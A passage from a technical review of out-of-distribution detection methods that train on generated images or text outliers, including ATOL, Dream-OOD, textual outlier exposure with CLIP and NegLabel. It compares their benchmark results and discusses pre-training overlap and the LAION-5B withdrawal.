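But the argument applies only to the generated outliers. Zheng and colleagues place the regions at random, so an artificial image labelled "cat" might not show a cat. To tell a real horse from a generated outlier that looks like one, the network may rely on traces left by the generator. The proof does not guarantee that this will make the network unsure about real photographs of unfamiliar things.

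In the experiments, it usually did. The figures are the average share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance, as are all FPR95 figures below:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN outliers, 2017 method | 55.6% | 76.7% | 85.5% |
| Best other generator-based method | 26.7% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| ATOL | 14.7% | 55.2% | 51.8% |
| ATOL with an untrained generator | 20.8% | 65.7% | Not reported |
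| ATOL with BigGAN, a stronger generator | 8.6% | 36.7% | 51.8% |

ATOL's main ImageNet result already uses BigGAN, so the same figure appears twice. ATOL still beat the other methods on both CIFAR sets when its generator had random weights and produced no recognisable objects. Keeping the latent regions for artificial ID images and outliers separate mattered much more than realism. When Zheng and colleagues let those regions overlap, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose to 87.6%. When they instead removed the loss that links artificial to real ID images, it was 22.3%.

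Lei and colleagues' independent results for ATOL were slightly better on CIFAR-10 but almost ten points worse on CIFAR-100. Neither paper uses one CIFAR set as OOD data for the other, so their CIFAR tests provide little evidence about near-OOD detection. Zheng and colleagues chose ATOL's settings by its detection performance on validation data, so a user still needs some OOD images for tuning.

### Dream-OOD

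In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted outliers that look like real photographs and lie just outside the known classes. They used Stable Diffusion, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text prompt. Nobody can write a prompt for something "almost a hen but not one", so their method, Dream-OOD, changes the numbers that represent the prompt.

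Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns each class name $y$ into a vector $\mathcal{T}(y)$. Du and colleagues first train an image network whose feature vector $z$, scaled to length one, points in the same direction as the vector for the image's class:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\mathcal{T}(y_j)^\top z/t}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $t$ is a temperature of 0.1. Photographs and class names now share one space, so a point in it can stand in for a prompt. The remaining steps are:

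1. Find training images whose features lie unusually far from their $k$-th nearest neighbour, as NPOS does for its feature-space outliers.
2. Add random noise to these features several times and keep the result furthest from the training data.
3. Rescale this vector to the length of the original class vector, put it in the prompt in place of the class name, and let Stable Diffusion generate an image.
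4. Train a classifier with an additional loss that separates the energies of ID images and generated images.

For ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, they generated 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 in total.

| Method | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.1% | 90.0% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| ReAct | 41.2% | 91.6% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
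| VOS | 49.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 89.0% | 46.7% | 85.9% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 92.0% | 40.3% | 90.2% |

On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD improved on ReAct, which needs no retraining, by only 2.4 points. Its gain on CIFAR-100 was much larger but varied between test sets. It misclassified 1.1% of the images in iSUN as in-distribution, compared with 70.9% of those in Places365. Both sets consist of photographs of scenes, so content alone is unlikely to explain the difference. One guess is that the network learned to recognise traces of shrinking in the generated images, as networks trained on OpenImages apparently did.

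The amount of noise determines whether the generated images are actually outliers. Du and colleagues use nearly the same procedure, with less noise and more typical starting images, to generate extra ID images. Training on those raised ImageNet-100 accuracy from 87.3% to 88.5%. Too little noise therefore contaminates the outlier set with ID images, while too much produces images so far from the ID data that they barely help. Mixing the vectors of two class names also easily produced images that were still ID. Checking all 100,000 images by eye would take about 139 hours at five seconds each.

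The printed noise level could also mislead anyone repeating the work. Du and colleagues report variances from 0.02 to 0.2, but these may be standard deviations. The text encoder of this version of Stable Diffusion produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a variance of 0.02 would add noise of length about 3.9 to a feature vector of length one, and the result would point in a mostly random direction. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, the noise has a length of about 0.55, which fits much better with their pictures of jellyfish and ladybirds changing gradually as the noise increases.

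Using ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures of the other 900 ImageNet classes as outliers gave an AUROC of 87.8% on ImageNet-100, surprisingly lower than for the MSP without any outliers. Du and colleagues attribute Dream-OOD's advantage to outliers near the edge of the ID data. Their main tables do not include OE with real photographs, so they do not show how much performance is lost by generating the outliers.

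### Training on words

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. Because CLIP puts text and images in the same space, a phrase can also serve as an outlier.

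Park, Mok and colleagues (2023), in *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection*, leave CLIP unchanged and train a linear classifier on its image features. They add the OE loss with the usual weight of 0.5, but apply it to text features. They also add random noise to the text vectors to narrow the gap between image and text vectors, which occupy somewhat different parts of the space even when they match.

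The first experiment drew its outliers from four image collections, using either the pictures or only the class names. The ID data were 20 ImageNet classes, and the OOD data were ten similar ones. Without outliers, FPR95 was 21.5%.

| Outliers | Textures | Places | SUN (scenes) | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (5,640 to 10,000) | 29.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% | 36.2% | 24.6% |
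| Class names (47 to 110) | 19.6% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 13.4% | 16.1% |

A poor choice of collection was worse than using no outliers when the outliers were images. Every collection helped when names were used instead, and the choice mattered much less. This is direct evidence that words can reduce the dependence on a particular outlier set, at least for this small pair of datasets.

Park and colleagues then generated texts from the ID data, so that users would need no other collection:

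- **Words.** A text model proposes words for each ID image. Park and colleagues skip the closest matches, keep the next 25 and delete class names.
- **Descriptions.** The language model GPT-3 describes each class, and they remove the class name.
- **Captions.** The captioning model BLIP-2 describes ID images, and they keep 15% of the captions.

Many of these texts describe ID images. For the class "Siamese cat", the outliers include "short fur" and "two cats lying on a couch". Park and colleagues argue that CLIP does not link such descriptions closely to the class. Accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose from 72.4% to between 76.0% and 77.5%, so the overlap in meaning evidently did not stop the classifier from learning its classes. The caption filter is supposed to discard captions that are too close to the ID images, but the printed formula negates the distance and keeps the largest values, which would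 select the closest captions.

Captions gave an FPR95 of 58.2% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 73.8% for ordinary OE. That comparison favours the captions, because the OE figure comes from another paper and from a network without CLIP's pre-training. Without text outliers, Park and colleagues' own CLIP-based classifier accepted 93.9% of OOD images, so the texts plainly helped, but the starting point was weak. MCM, a 2022 method, applies softmax to an image's similarities to the ID class names and uses the highest probability as the score. With the same version of CLIP and OOD images from the same four collections, it reached an FPR95 of 43.9% without any training or outliers. The appendix to Park and colleagues' paper compares textual outliers with six post-hoc scores, but not with MCM.

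Very similar classes remained hard to tell apart. When half the species in a bird photograph collection were ID and the other half OOD, detectors trained with the best kind of text still accepted 80.3% of the OOD birds as ID, compared with 87.2% for OE. In *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data*, Lee, Mok and colleagues (2024) later trained detectors on text alone, without ID images, and used them to detect hateful images as well as OOD images.

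### NegLabel

Words can also help detect OOD images without any training. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, which gives CLIP thousands of extra labels that should not fit the ID images. NegLabel treats a photograph as OOD if it matches these negative labels better than the ID class names.

The candidates are the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. For each word, Jiang and colleagues compute its similarity to every ID class name and rank the classes from closest to furthest. They take the similarity at the 5% point of this ranking, which for ImageNet-1K is roughly the 50th-closest class, and keep the 10,000 words with the lowest values. Using the 50th-closest class prevents one odd class name from ruling out a useful word, but a synonym for a single ID class could still count as distant.

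For an image with vector $h$, ID labels $e_1,\dots,e_K$ and negative labels $\tilde e_1,\dots,\tilde e_M$, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,\tilde e_j)/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.01$. CLIP's similarities differ little between good and bad matches, and the small temperature magnifies the differences. Suppose there are two ID classes and three negative labels, with these invented similarities:

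| Label | Photo of a cat | Photo of an accordion |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" (ID) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "truck" (ID) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| "violin" (negative) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| "glacier" (negative) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| "coral" (negative) | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The cat scores above 0.999. For the accordion, a softmax over only "cat" and "truck" would give "truck" 88%, because there are no other options. With the negative labels included, the accordion's score is 0.13. None of the labels names an accordion, but "violin" is similar enough to keep the score low.

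Suppose "tabby" is also a negative label and has a similarity of 0.32 to the cat. The cat's score drops to 0.12, below the accordion's. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that negative labels can overlap with ID images, and they limit the effect by dividing the 10,000 words into 100 groups and averaging the groups' scores. If "tabby" affects only one group and the cat scores above 0.999 in the others, its average is 0.99. Averaging also dilutes the effect of "violin" on the accordion's score. If the accordion scores 0.94 in the 99 groups without that word, its average is about 0.93, still below the cat's.

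All the results below use the same version of CLIP with ImageNet-1K as ID data, although the first row comes from Park and colleagues and the others from Jiang and colleagues:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on captions as outliers | 29.6% | 57.1% | 66.8% | 79.3% | 58.2% | 85.9% |
| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% | 90.8% |
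| Fine-tuned CLIP, energy score | 26.1% | 36.0% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 39.9% | 91.5% |
| 10,000 random WordNet words | 9.1% | 28.7% | 45.1% | 55.9% | 34.7% | 92.0% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% | 94.2% |

Random words account for about half of NegLabel's improvement over MCM, and choosing distant words accounts for the rest. However, using only the 100 most distant words gave an AUROC of 53.2%, barely above chance, while 100 random words gave 90.3%. Words that fit no image provide no information, much like outlier images that are too easy to detect.

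Jiang and colleagues support the use of many words with a simple model. They assume that an ID image matches each negative label with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$, independently for each label. Under this assumption, the number of matches separates ID from OOD images better as the list grows. With $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.03$, for example, FPR95 would be about 31% for 1,000 words and practically zero for 10,000. The measured values were 36.1% and 25.4%, and FPR95 rose to 31.7% with 50,000 words. Jiang and colleagues note that many words overlap in meaning, so they do not provide independent evidence, and that longer lists include words closer to the ID classes.

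NegLabel also performed well on ID images in an unfamiliar style, where OE is weak. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, its FPR95 was 27.4%, compared with 70.1% for MCM. The score adds up the similarities to all the ID classes, so a sketch of a dog can still score as ID when CLIP confuses two breeds.

### Later ways of choosing the words

Successors to NegLabel have mostly changed where the words come from or how the detector uses them. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) condenses a large set of outlier class names into a few representative vectors and generates additional vectors that are harder to distinguish from the ID classes. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to generate likely outlier classes. When speckle noise corrupted the ID images, this method had an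 average FPR95 of 46.5%, compared with 71.0% for MCM. Most of the gain came from plants and scenes. On textures, FPR95 fell only from 78.5% to 74.0%, perhaps because object names describe patterns poorly.

*NegAS* (2026) extends negative labels to object detection, which requires a model to locate each object in an image as well as name it. A language model proposes candidate labels based on the ID class names, and the method compares each candidate with every ID name. A list written for the task should contain fewer useless words than WordNet, but it also depends on the language model and the prompt, so researchers need to publish the list itself if others are to repeat their results.

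### What "unseen" means after pre-training

A photograph of an orchid is unlike anything in the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch without outliers, but CLIP has almost certainly trained on orchids with captions that name them. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, an image is OOD if its class is not on the list of ID labels, regardless of what CLIP learned earlier. The task for CLIP is therefore closer to recognising a class it was trained on that is missing from the list than to detecting something new.

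The iNaturalist test images show 110 kinds of plant. WordNet contains a great many plant names, while ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, so the words NegLabel mines probably include names of the test plants or their close relatives. With just 200 mined words, NegLabel accepted only 2.6% of the plant images as in-distribution, but 50.9% of the SUN scenes. OpenOOD's rule against shared classes would exclude an outlier set of plant photographs here, and the same reasoning applies to a list of plant names.

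This overlap makes the result weak evidence about how the detector would handle a new factory defect or a medical condition that web captions rarely mention, although the detector is still just as useful for rejecting plants. Comparing NegLabel with MCM is still fair because both use the same CLIP, but a comparison with OE trained from scratch would also measure the effect of pre-training. A better test would use kinds of images that are scarce on the web, or that nobody had published when the model was trained.

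Dream-OOD has a less direct form of the same problem. Its prompts contain no OOD class names, but Stable Diffusion's training images came from the web and surely include plants, textures and scenes. ATOL comes closest to removing the dependence on auxiliary data. On CIFAR, its standard generator trains only on the ID images, and even an untrained generator works fairly well.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

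Du and colleagues say Stable Diffusion was trained on 5 billion image-caption pairs from LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit, published the dataset as a list of web addresses with captions, not as image files. It took the list offline in December 2023, three months after Du and colleagues' paper appeared, because Stanford researchers had reported that some addresses led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B.

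As with Tiny Images, outsiders found harmful material in LAION's automatically gathered collection when others were already using it, and LAION withdrew the collection. Unlike the creators of Tiny Images, LAION then released a cleaned replacement. Researchers can therefore search the new list of image addresses for test OOD classes, or train another generator on the images. They still cannot recreate the original training data exactly, partly because listed images disappear from the web. The cleaning also does not change copies of Stable Diffusion that had already been trained.

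Dream-OOD is nevertheless easier to repeat than OE with Tiny Images, because researchers can use the ID data and the released Stable Diffusion weights to vary the noise or generate new outliers without LAION-5B. For OE with Tiny Images, released weights allow only further tests of a finished classifier. NegLabel is easier still to repeat, because it involves no training and uses only CLIP's public weights, WordNet and the test images.

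However, researchers cannot tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. OpenAI never released CLIP's training images, so outsiders cannot count how many show the test classes. Having the weights also does not resolve the ethical question, which is more serious for a generator than for an OE classifier because a generator can produce pictures that resemble its training images.

Some methods use a model whose weights are not public. Park and colleagues generated their descriptions with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only as an online service and shut down in January 2024. Anyone who wants the same descriptions now needs a saved copy of the text, which is far smaller and easier to inspect than 79 million images.
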